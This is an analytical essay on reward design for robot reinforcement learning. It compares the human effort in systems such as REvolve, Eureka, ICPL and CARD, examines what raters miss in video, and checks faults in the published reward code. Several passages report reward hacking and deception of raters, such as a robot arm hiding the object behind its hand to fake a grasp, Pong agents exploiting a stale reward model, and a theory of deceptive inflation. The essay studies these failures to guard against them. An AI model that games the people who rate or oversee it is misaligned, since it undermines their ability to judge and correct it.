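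Before the car changes its behaviour, the model describes the planned change in everyday language for the passenger to approve or correct. This catches misunderstandings early, which matters more in a car than in a simulator. But the passenger has to judge the description without having seen the new behaviour. The model left the number for collision risk at 5, so its description is unlikely to mention that the penalty fell. The software could avoid this by leaving the collision weight out of the average, or by calculating the final weights first and showing the model what had changed.

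Martinez-Baselga and colleagues report that, in simulation, the car's behaviour changed as requested. Passengers can keep giving feedback during the drive, and the model receives the full history each time, so a later remark can refine or cancel an earlier one.

In other systems, language acts on different parts of the controller. In *LiFT-MPC* (2026), the controller plans using a forecast of outside conditions over the next few steps, and feedback in words corrects that forecast. In *SAS-Prompt* (2025), a language model adjusts the control parameters of a table-tennis robot directly, without a reward function. The user states a goal in words instead of giving a series of corrections. The model has to work out what went wrong with each shot from records of earlier attempts, including the positions of the ball and paddle, before it chooses new settings and explains them.

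## How much human effort the feedback loops save

Someone teaching a simulated robot by correction needs a couple of messages and about a minute of watching for each. A REvolve search on the driving task needs ten raters and two weeks of training. Counting messages and comparisons isn't enough to compare the two, because the human effort in a feedback loop has several parts:

- the number of judgments, whether they are comments, comparisons or corrections
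- the minutes of attention each judgment takes
- the expertise the person needs
- the waiting time between one judgment and the next
- the preparation before the loop starts, such as prompts, templates and descriptions of the environment

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) shows that the number of comparisons can be a misleading measure of human effort. The researchers trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between clips of one or two seconds. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as some earlier studies, whose raters judged whole runs, but used less than ten times as much human time.

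The table sets their robot experiments beside the loops that use language models.

| System | Judgments | What people watched | Who they were | Wait between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward, Stack Cube | 2 comments | 2 videos | the researchers | half an hour to ten hours |
| Eureka, humanoid dialogue | 4 comments | 4 videos, plus GPT-4's replies | apparently the researchers | one training run |
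| ICPL | 49 comparisons | 30 videos, and 5 of them again | volunteers new to the tasks | one round of training |
| REvolve, driving | 1,400 comparisons | 2,800 clips of 30–40 seconds | ten volunteers per generation | about 50 hours |
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | 700 comparisons | 1,400 clips of 1–2 seconds | mostly contractors | none, as training carries on meanwhile |

The table leaves out preparation, which takes most of the expertise. REvolve's raters need no engineering knowledge, but the person who sets up the search does. For the driving task, Hazra and colleagues wrote a task description with target speeds, a page of advice on reward code, and a Python class listing the quantities a reward could use. These quantities include the last four steering values, the distance to whatever is in front of the car, and the distance to the nearest point on a list of positions that also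 had to be supplied. They gave the variables unfamiliar names and left out the name of the simulator so that GPT-4 could not recall a published reward. The running and door tasks each needed their own prompt and class.

### Fourteen hundred comparisons

In each generation of REvolve, ten raters judge 20 pairs of clips each:

10 raters × 20 pairs × 7 generations = 1,400 comparisons

A full search trains 112 policies, with 12.5 comparisons for every policy trained. Each comparison involves two policies, so the average policy appears in 25 comparisons.

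If a rater watches each clip once in full and decides as soon as it ends, the viewing time depends on whether the clips play one after another or side by side.

| | In turn | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 60–80 seconds | 30–40 seconds |
| One rater, one generation | 20–27 minutes | 10–13 minutes |
| Ten raters, one generation | 3.3–4.4 hours | 1.7–2.2 hours |
| Ten raters, whole search | 23–31 hours | 12–16 hours |

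These estimates are low because few people can follow two cars at once, and a rater who misses a swerve will probably replay the clip. Ticking the boxes also adds almost six hours over the whole search if it takes 15 seconds per pair.

Even so, training takes far longer than rating. Training one generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 NVIDIA A100 processors, so seven generations take about 350 hours (just over two weeks), or 5,600 processor-hours. If all ten raters work at the same time, they finish a generation in under half an hour, less than 1% of the training time. Assuming $1.50 per processor-hour and $20 per hour of rating, the search costs about $8,400 in computing and $620 for 31 hours of rating.

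Christiano and colleagues made the same calculation for an Atari game, putting the computing at about $25 and five hours of labour, at the US minimum wage, at about $36. Economising on human answers made sense there, but it would save very little in REvolve. Buying more ratings for REvolve might even be worthwhile, because they need no extra training runs, but the software would have to change to benefit from them. With a fixed Elo step of 32, the hundredth comparison can move a rating as far as the first, so the ratings stay noisy however many comparisons people make. Shrinking the step over time, or fitting all the comparisons together, would fix this.

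Hazra and colleagues save effort by asking people for comparisons instead of marks. Someone giving marks out of ten would probably be generous in the first generation, when most policies are poor, and stricter by the seventh. Early and late marks would then not be comparable, and people would have to mark the early clips again. A judgment that one car drove better than another stays valid, so the software can keep using it as new policies arrive.

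The 1,400 comparisons cover a single search. Hazra and colleagues ran two random seeds on each of three tasks, so if every search had the same number of raters, the human-guided version alone took 8,400 comparisons, not counting the final rankings by fresh raters.

### Does a learned reward model need far more data?

The main alternative is to train a neural network on people's choices and use it as the reward, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The older methods that ICPL was compared with work this way. Hazra and colleagues say RLHF needs far more data than REvolve ("RLHF >> REvolve") because the network has to take in video, which calls for a large model. As a reference point, they cite I3D, a video classifier trained on a dataset of 650,000 clips, which is 464 times REvolve's 1,400 comparisons.

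A video classifier is a poor comparison because it has to learn to recognise actions in raw footage, while a reward model for a simulated robot can use the same simulator data as the policy. In Christiano and colleagues' work, people watched video, but the reward model received the robot's observations and actions.

Their system ran three processes at once. The policy trained on a network's current estimate of the reward. Software showed people pairs of short clips of the policy's recent behaviour, and they could prefer one clip, call the two equal or say they could not compare them. The network adjusted its reward estimates to fit all the answers so far. Most of the people were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task.

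With 700 human comparisons per task, the older method nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward across eight simulated robot tasks. With 1,400 comparisons answered by a program that was always correct, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. On these tasks, it therefore needed about half as many human comparisons as REvolve used. The difference in time is larger, since people took three to five seconds on average to answer. At that rate, 700 answers take 35 to 58 minutes, compared with at least 12 hours of viewing for REvolve.

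These tasks were easier than REvolve's, so the comparison favours the older method. Atari games are a closer match because the agents learn from images, as REvolve's camera-equipped car does. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons per game, which is four times REvolve's count but only about five hours of labour. The results were more mixed and sometimes fell well short of ordinary training.

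The evidence for the claim is strongest for robot hands. In the *ICPL* tests, 15,000 comparisons were not enough for the older methods to teach either simulated hand to turn an object reliably. The hand in REvolve has a different task, opening a door, but a learned reward model might well need ten times as many comparisons there. Neither set of results supports a saving by a factor of several hundred.

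Clip length accounts for much of the difference in time. Christiano and colleagues found that the network learned more per comparison from longer clips but less per frame, and that beyond a certain length the time a person needed grew roughly in proportion to the clip. This suggests that clips of 30 to 40 seconds use a person's time inefficiently. But a task like REvolve's may need them, because nobody can tell from two seconds of video whether a driver is considerate.

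REvolve requires longer clips, but it produces a readable reward program that people can reuse without new ratings. Hazra and colleagues used the program to train new driving policies in two unfamiliar simulated environments. In one with similar traffic, the average fitness score was 0.86, against 0.73 for Eureka's reward. In one with heavier traffic, it was 0.68 against 0.57, although the car lasted only 135 of the 1,000 steps on average. If a reward works in several environments, the effort of rating is spread over all of them. A learned network might carry over as well, but Hazra and colleagues did not test one.

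### Savings compared with what?

The effort a feedback loop saves depends on what people would have done otherwise. In reward design, the obvious alternatives are having an expert tune a reward by hand, writing a fitness formula and letting the search run automatically, or having people label preferences for a reward model.

REvolve takes less of an expert's time than hand-tuning but more computing time. Tuning the expert's driving reward took about 17 training runs, while a REvolve search takes up to 112. For running and door opening, the "expert" rewards were the ones that ship with the simulation software, used without further tuning. The study shows that REvolve beats these rewards, but it can't show how many hours of expert work a search replaces, because no expert spent two weeks and 112 training runs improving one.

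The comparison with a handwritten formula is less favourable. Hazra and colleagues wrote a formula for each task anyway, so in their study collecting ratings added to the work. REvolve Auto used those formulas in place of ratings, so comparing it with the human-guided version shows how much the ratings improved the results. The table gives the Elo gap between the two versions' final policies, as judged by new raters, and how often a person would be expected to prefer the human-guided policy given that gap.

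| Task | REvolve's lead over REvolve Auto | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 46 points | 57% |
| Humanoid running | 72 points | 60% |
| Opening a door | 70 points | 60% |

For driving, 1,400 comparisons produced a car that people would prefer slightly more often than the one produced by a page of formulas. Because the gaps are small and the ratings are noisy, the true advantage could be larger or close to zero.

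Someone who uses REvolve on a new task and isn't writing a paper could skip the fitness formula. That would save almost no work if the task is opening a door, but perhaps weeks if it is making a humanoid run like a person.

### When people were the fitness function

Researchers had used people in place of a fitness function for decades before language models wrote reward functions. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveys about 250 papers on this approach. He traces the field to a program Richard Dawkins described in 1986, in which a user picked the most appealing of several insect-like drawings and the computer bred new variants from it. Later systems evolved music, hearing-aid settings, coffee blends and robot movements. In one, children chose the most interesting of nine moving Lego robots, and good results appeared after only five to seven generations.

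Takagi calls human fatigue the field's biggest remaining problem. A computer can run thousands of generations, but people usually manage 10 or 20 at most. Each generation also has few candidates, because they have to fit on a screen or in the user's memory. Music and films are the most tiring to judge because they play one after another, so the user has to compare them from memory.

Raters judge a robot's rollouts by watching videos. An ICPL rater compares six videos in a round, while a REvolve rater compares only two at a time but has to watch many more. ICPL runs for five rounds and REvolve for seven generations, both below Takagi's limit on the number of generations. REvolve also reduces each rater's work by dividing it among ten people. One person doing all the rating would have to compare 200 pairs per generation, or up to four and a half hours of clips.

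Language models also ease the problem by starting from sensible candidates. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) applied a similar idea to pictures, using a system that could generate only one class of image, such as faces or shoes, in the hope that users would spend less time on useless candidates. GPT-4's first reward programs likewise already contain terms for speed and falling. Raters would tire of a random search over programs long before it found either term.

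The older systems also offer ways to save raters' attention that the language-model loops have barely used. In a system that learned to classify damage in stainless steel, people intervened only every hundredth generation, and a formula handled the others. Robot designers could similarly let a rough fitness score run most of a search and ask people to step in when it starts to favour odd behaviour. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2002), a Japanese version of the survey, describes music programs whose listeners judge a melody while it plays, so that single phrases get scores. If a rater pressed a button whenever a simulated car twitched, GPT-4 would likewise get the exact moment of the fault, with no extra viewing.

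Whether people benefit from choosing between candidates depends on their expertise. In a study of lighting for computer graphics, it helped beginners but gave experienced designers no significant benefit, because they already knew what they wanted and could set the lights directly. Likewise, an engineer who knows which term a reward lacks may find it quicker to write the term than to judge 200 pairs of videos.

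Some early systems also reduced raters' work by predicting their scores. *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues, 2006) trained a predictor of the user's scores for a system that designs tiny mechanical resonators. In *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation* (Suga, Ogata and Sugano, 2008), users rated a few representative candidates and software estimated the rest. The study also found that people's preferences changed easily during the interaction, which is a problem for any predictor trained on their earlier preferences.

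### Handing the judging to software

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that produces reward code without human feedback. A language model writes the reward, and an ordinary program evaluates it. The program reports how each reward component changed during training, much like Eureka's reward reflection. It also picks the policy's highest- and lowest-scoring runs and lists their details at regular intervals, as a substitute for watching the video.

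CARD's more original part is a test that it runs before training. It stores runs from earlier policies and records which ones succeeded. When the language model writes a new reward function, CARD calculates what each stored run would have earned under it. A sensible reward function should give more to the successes. Suppose a robot arm pressed a button in 50 steps and would earn 60 points, while a failed run lasted 200 steps and would earn 160. The failure has the higher total only because it went on longer, so CARD compares the reward per step, 1.2 for the success and 0.8 for the failure. (The full formula also discounts later steps.) If too few successes score higher than the failures, CARD skips the training run and prompts the language model for a better reward function.

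CARD uses much less computing than Eureka because it writes one program and improves it over two rounds, while one Eureka run writes 80. Sun and colleagues report that CARD's rewards did as well as or better than an expert's on 10 of 12 robot-arm tasks. They compared CARD with the one-shot version of Text2Reward, which leaves out the human comments, so the experiment doesn't show whether CARD's automatic feedback is better or worse than a person's.

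CARD also needs a reliable way to tell which runs succeeded, and people often don't have one. Such a success signal is the simplest form of fitness score. CARD's test can't distinguish between two humanoids that both reach the finish line, even if one of them waddles, and it needs at least one success and one failure to compare.

Human comparisons could fill that gap. After one generation, REvolve has 200 judgments about which of two clips is better. Before a policy is trained on a new reward program, software could check whether the program ranks each pair as the raters did. Each driving policy takes about 50 processor-hours to train, so rejecting even a few bad programs per generation would save more money than the raters cost. The similar filter in the Gran Turismo system ran short of preferences, but REvolve would have enough after its first generation.

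The Gran Turismo system is also the best test so far of replacing the human rater with a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. Having GPT-4.1 make the 40 comparisons in a run spared people most of the watching, with little apparent harm to the results. When a language model also wrote the comments, most of the agents were invalid. The reliable arrangement that took the least human effort had a person watch four winners and write four comments.

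An automatic judge's mistakes can do more harm to a search than a person's. People judge inconsistently, but Takagi cites simulations in which a realistic amount of inconsistency hardly affected the outcome of an evolutionary search. Random errors tend to cancel over many comparisons. If a model always mistakes a fast, jerky run for an athletic one, its errors don't cancel, and a search that keeps the winners will produce more and more jerky runners.

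A judge trained on people's early choices can also go out of date. *Human-guided Robot Behavior Learning* (2020) trains a neural network to label pairs in place of people, to cut the one to four hours of human time that earlier methods needed. Christiano and colleagues used simulated raters to test what happens when human feedback stops early. With comparisons only from the beginning of training, the network learned just part of the true reward, and the policies exploited what was missing. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score, which led to endless rallies. The early clips contained nothing like those rallies, so the raters had never marked them as bad. A team that replaces its raters with a network would still need to show people a few pairs from each new generation, chosen from behavior that has appeared since the last check.

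## What raters miss when they judge from video

Showing raters new pairs from every generation doesn't reveal what the videos leave out. If two policies look the same on video, a rater can't tell them apart, even if one would wreck a real robot. If a policy looks better for a reason the rater can't see, it still wins, and its reward code goes into the next prompt. Selection by raters therefore favours policies that look good. Most of those probably are good, but one that only looks good gets the same rating and also survives.

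A fitness formula has blind spots too, and they overlap only partly with those of a rater.

| Missing from a short clip | Example | Would a formula detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, and anything the robot hides | a hand in front of an object | Yes, because the simulator knows where everything is |
| Forces | a knee motor at its limit in every stride | Only if the formula includes forces |
| Rare events | one crash in a hundred runs | Yes, given enough test runs |
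| Other training runs | the same reward code, trained again | Only if someone pays for the retraining |
| Situations outside the test | heavy traffic | No |
| The reward code | a term that has no effect | No, because a formula also scores only behaviour |

A rater who watches a video of a humanoid running smoothly cannot tell how much torque its knees are using, and the rewards printed in REvolve show the problem. The expert's reward for the humanoid deducts points for large joint torques, but the best reward from REvolve's human-guided search does not. The best reward for the robot hand takes joint speeds and forces as inputs but uses neither. These omissions don't matter in simulation, where motors never wear out, but they would on a real robot. The simulator records every force and motor manufacturers publish limits, so software can easily reject any policy that exceeds them before a rater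 sees it.

### A hand in front of the camera

Raters can misjudge depth in video. Christiano and colleagues had people judge videos of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge distances.

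The robot could learn to block the camera's view without any notion of fooling people, because people preferred clips that looked like grasping, and blocking the view is much easier to learn than closing the fingers around an object. A second camera at the side would have shown that the robot wasn't grasping the object, and so would one line of code that checks whether the object has left the table.

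A view from the driver's seat makes jerky steering obvious, while a view from above shows the car's position in its lane. Showing both demands more attention, because a rater comparing two policies then has four videos to follow. Hazra and colleagues leave the comparison of first-person and third-person views to future work.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the general theory for raters who see only part of what happens. Let G be the true worth of a run and Ĝ the worth that a rater believes it has after watching. The two differ by the rater's error:

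Ĝ = G + (amount overrated) − (amount underrated)

In their model, training on people's choices finds the policy with the highest average Ĝ. Suppose this policy is truly worse than some other policy. Its lead in Ĝ must then come from the errors, so raters either overrate it more than the better policy or underrate it less. Lang and colleagues call the two cases deceptive inflation and overjustification. Some invented numbers for three robot arms show both:

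| Arm | True worth | Overrated by | Underrated by | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps quickly, but its elbow blocks the view | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Holds its hand in front of the object | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Grasps, then spends time showing the object to the camera | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Raters rank the best arm last. The second arm overtakes it through deceptive inflation, and the third through overjustification, by wasting time proving that it did the job. Lang and colleagues also show that designers who know exactly what raters saw, and how raters fill in the rest, can sometimes infer the true worth. In other cases the raters' choices fit several answers, and more of the same feedback doesn't settle which is right.

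The theory fits Christiano and colleagues' method better than it fits REvolve or ICPL. Christiano's method trains the policy directly on a network that predicts what people will prefer, so training repeatedly reinforces any trick that raises the prediction. In REvolve, the policy trains on reward code, and raters only choose among at most 112 results. A policy that hides the object behind its hand would have to arise from the code by accident before anyone could prefer it. Elaborate tricks are therefore much less likely, which is an advantage of searching over programs.

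Raters still make ordinary mistakes. One ICPL volunteer picked the slower of two humanoids because they ran in different directions. A speed readout under each video would have prevented that mistake, but it would also tempt raters to choose by the number, which is a problem if they are meant to judge the gait.

### Failures too rare to see

The average policy in REvolve's driving search appears in 25 comparisons. If a policy crashes the car in one clip out of 20, and every comparison uses a new clip, the chance that no rater sees a crash is 0.95²⁵, or 28%. If it crashes in one clip out of 100, the chance is 78%.

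Even when a rater sees the crash, it may not change the rating much. Elo counts a crash as one lost comparison. Against an equally rated opponent, the crashed car loses 16 points, the same as if the other car had only taken a bend slightly better, and one ordinary win roughly makes up for it. The rater can tick the box for collision avoidance, which signals to GPT-4 that something went wrong, but the rating doesn't reflect that one mistake is far worse than another.

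Watching more video is a poor way to catch rare crashes. To be 95% sure that a car crashes in fewer than one clip out of 100, somebody would have to watch about 300 clips without seeing a crash, or nearly three hours of video for one policy. Software can count collisions in the same 300 runs automatically, so collisions are well suited to a hard limit, a check that a policy must pass whatever its rating. The Gran Turismo experiment set such a limit for finished agents, based on time spent off the track or touching other cars. Applying a limit of this kind during the search would leave raters to choose among cars that don't crash.

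A limit on collisions works better here than a collision term in a combined score, which would let a car make up for a crash by driving well the rest of the time.

Neither human ratings nor collision counts account for luck in training. REvolve trains one policy on each reward program, so each rating reflects a single training run. Anyone who reuses the program trains a new policy that no rater has seen, and performance can vary widely. When Hazra and colleagues trained cars on the winning driving reward in a new environment, where a complete run takes 1,500 steps, the cars lasted 1,146 steps on average with a standard deviation of 297. Retraining the few best programs at the end of a search, and showing raters the new policies next to the old ones, would reveal which programs owed their rating to a lucky run. For driving, this takes about 50 processor-hours per policy.

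### From quiet streets to heavy traffic

On the streets where the search took place, new raters scored REvolve's best car 11 Elo points below a human driver, so they would be expected to prefer the car in 48% of comparisons. Hazra and colleagues also compared the human with new cars trained on the same reward code in two unfamiliar environments. One had similar traffic but marked lanes and a different landscape, and the other had several cars manoeuvring around the agent.

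| Driver | F, similar traffic | Steps out of 1,500 | F, heavy traffic | Steps out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.95 | 1,500 | 0.75 | 1,000 |
| REvolve's reward | 0.86 | 1,146 | 0.68 | 135 |
| Eureka's reward | 0.73 | 759 | 0.57 | 99 |
| Expert's reward | 0.71 | 710 | 0.48 | 71 |

In heavy traffic, the car trained on REvolve's reward crashed much sooner than the human, yet their scores on F are similar. F seems to be an average over the steps a car survives, with a crash counting as −1 for a single step. A car that scores 0.69 on each of 134 steps and then crashes would average 0.68. Only the step count shows how badly the cars did. A rater who happened to see a clip from before the crash might have been satisfied too.

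Hazra and colleagues suggest that the cars crash because the policy's vision sometimes fails to detect oncoming cars. Its view of the road is four consecutive frames of 100 by 256 pixels, which is not much for judging how fast another car is approaching. The results are consistent with a vision problem, since the cars crashed early whichever reward they were trained on.

The trained cars also had the same controls. At each step, the policy picks one of 33 steering angles and turns the throttle on or off, but it has no brake. The human drove in a driving simulator and presumably had a brake pedal.

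The raters may have judged the driving on quiet streets accurately. They never watched a car in heavy traffic, and the cars that crashed there were new policies, so the comparison does not show that they misjudged anything. It would still be a mistake to take an Elo rating close to a human's as a sign that the car drives like a human in general.

The comparison also cannot separate weak vision from a weak reward. One test would be to train a car on the same reward but give it the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly. If that car also crashed within a couple of hundred steps, the reward or the controls would be the more likely cause. REvolve's lead over Eureka in heavy traffic is only 36 steps, with standard deviations of about 30, so it is weak evidence about which reward is better.

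Longer clips from the original streets would not have revealed any of this, because the traffic there was light. A better test puts the car into situations chosen to be difficult, such as a van parked across the lane or a car pulling out of a side road. This needs no new training, so a team could test every finalist policy this way and show raters the results. Raters are well placed to judge these clips, since it is hard to write a formula for whether a car dealt sensibly with a blocked lane.

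### What the winning reward pays for

Hazra and colleagues print the best driving reward function in full, so anyone can calculate the rewards it gave the car. The calculations below are based on that code, and the paper doesn't report them as findings. Two versions of the paper print the same program, so a misprint is unlikely, but the program used to train the car could still differ in some detail.

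At every step without a crash, and with the car moving at 4.5 metres per second or more, the program adds up three terms:

- Speed: between 1.52 and 1.76 if the car is in the target band of 9.0 to 10.5 metres per second, with the maximum in the middle, and 0.24 if it is outside.
- Position: exp(−d / 0.1), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest point on the intended path. This is 1 on the point itself, 0.37 at ten centimetres and almost 0 at half a metre.
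- Steering: 0.5 × exp(−s / 0.1), where s is the standard deviation of the last four steering values. This is 0.5 for steady steering.

The last line of the program clips the total to between −1 and 1. Inside the target band, the speed term alone is above 1, so the other two terms cannot change the result.

| Car | Speed term | Position term | Steering term | Sum | Reward after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
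| 9.75 m/s, on the path, steady (s = 0) | 1.76 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.26 | 1 |
| 9.75 m/s, 1 m off the path, weaving (s = 0.3) | 1.76 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.79 | 1 |
| 8.5 m/s, 5 cm off, nearly steady (s = 0.02) | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 8.5 m/s, 20 cm off, less steady (s = 0.1) | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

REvolve's raters had asked for smoother steering, and the winning reward program has a term for it. But that term and the one for staying on the path affect the reward only when the car is too slow or too fast. At the target speed of 9.75 metres per second, a car that weaves a metre off its path gets the same reward as one that drives perfectly.

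The car still drove well, with an F of 0.84, and raters liked it. A car that wanders far from its path eventually hits something, which ends the run and any chance of further reward, so learning to avoid crashes may have kept it on the road. It may also have learned to steer well while it was gathering speed and continued to do so afterwards. Either way, the reward terms meant to produce good driving don't seem to be why the car looked right. It could drive badly on a wide, empty road, where wandering wouldn't lead to a crash.

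The best driving reward from REvolve Auto has the same fault in a stronger form. One of its terms is the distance to the nearest object ahead, divided by 20 metres and capped at 1. On a clear road this term is 1, so any car that moves at 4.5 metres per second or more gets the maximum reward, however it steers. The car trained with this reward scored 0.81 on F. Neither F nor the human ratings revealed the fault, because both are based on how the car drives rather than on the reward code.

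### Waiting costs more than crashing

The same program may also have contributed to the trouble in heavy traffic. After clipping, a step with a collision gets a reward of −1, the same as any step below 4.5 metres per second. The program doesn't use the distance to the car ahead, so the policy can learn to avoid other cars only from collisions.

The learning algorithm adds up future rewards, with each step counting for 99% of the step before it. At 1 point per step, driving freely from now on is worth about 100. If the car crashes, it gets −1 and the run ends. If it waits n steps behind an obstacle and then drives freely, the total is

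200 × 0.99ⁿ − 100

Waiting 10 steps gives about 81 and waiting 50 steps gives about 21, both far better than crashing. Waiting 70 steps gives −1, the same as a crash, and beyond that the car would do better to drive into the obstacle. In heavy traffic the limit would be shorter, because the road afterwards is not clear and reaching it is worth less than 100.

On the quiet streets a car rarely needs to wait, so raters would have had little chance to see how it chose between waiting and moving. The penalty for standing still came from the prompts, not from the raters. The prompt for combining two programs instructs GPT-4 to treat collisions and inactivity as more important than everything else.

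This doesn't show that REvolve's reward caused the crashes. Cars trained on the expert's reward, which penalizes getting within six metres of an object, crashed even sooner. But slowing down is a large part of driving in traffic, and a car trained on REvolve's reward loses points whenever it slows down.

The printed rewards for the other two tasks contain smaller faults. In the running task, a term labelled as encouraging stability deducts 0.05 times the variance of the four numbers that describe the torso's orientation. For a humanoid standing upright and facing forwards, those numbers are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their variance is 0.19. Leaning forward 30 degrees lowers the variance to 0.16, so the term penalises leaning slightly less than standing upright. This makes no practical difference, because the deduction never exceeds about 0.01 per step, while running at the winner's average speed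 earns 0.76.

That program contains nothing about gait, although the prompt asked for human-like movement. If raters preferred the way this humanoid ran, they were choosing a gait that the policy happened to learn. Training again with the same program might produce a humanoid that flails.

The distance term in the robot hand's reward has the wrong sign. It is −1 when the palm is at the door handle and −0.95 when the palm is half a metre away, so moving away from the handle slightly raises the reward. A bonus of 100 for opening the door outweighs this.

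### Reading and testing the code

Hazra and colleagues list readable rewards as one of REvolve's advantages over a learned reward network. They argue that people can interpret each component and how the components combine, and so can scrutinise the rewards and adjust them to meet safety standards.

The faults above support half of that argument. A calculator was enough to find them, whereas a neural network would have hidden them among thousands of weights. But the code was readable throughout the search, and the faults were still there at the end. Labels make such faults easy to overlook, since someone who skims a line called "smoothness reward" will assume that it rewards smoothness. GPT-4 received statistics for each component during training, but these would not have helped much, because a component's values look the same whether or not the clipping later cancels them.

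Expertise only partly solves this problem. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) had experts design rewards for a small simulated task. The Eureka paper cites this study's survey on trial and error. The experts typically judged how good or bad each situation was by itself and gave it a matching number. But a reinforcement-learning algorithm maximises the total over time, so numbers that each look sensible can add up to a reward for the wrong task. The experts also tended to fit their rewards to the learning algorithm they were using, so a reward that worked for one algorithm could fail for another.

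The driving reward has this kind of mistake. It penalizes both standing still in the road and crashing, and each penalty looks reasonable on its own. The problem appears only when someone adds up the standing-still penalty over a long wait and compares it with the crash penalty. An expert reading the code line by line could easily approve both.

Running the code on invented situations is more reliable than reading it, and takes less than a second because it needs no training. For the driving reward, a designer could describe a steady car and a weaving car, both moving at 9.75 metres per second, and check that the steady car gets a higher reward. The steady car doesn't, so the program would fail this check before anyone trained a car on it. For the hand, the designer would only need to compare the rewards at two distances from the door handle. Checking the program against the raters' stored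 choices could also catch the driving fault, because two cars at the target speed get the same total even when raters prefer the smoother one.

Experts tend to make mistakes about a run's total reward, so some of these tests should compare whole runs. Under the published driving reward, a car that waits 100 steps behind a stationary van and then drives freely totals about −27, while a car that drives into the van totals −1.
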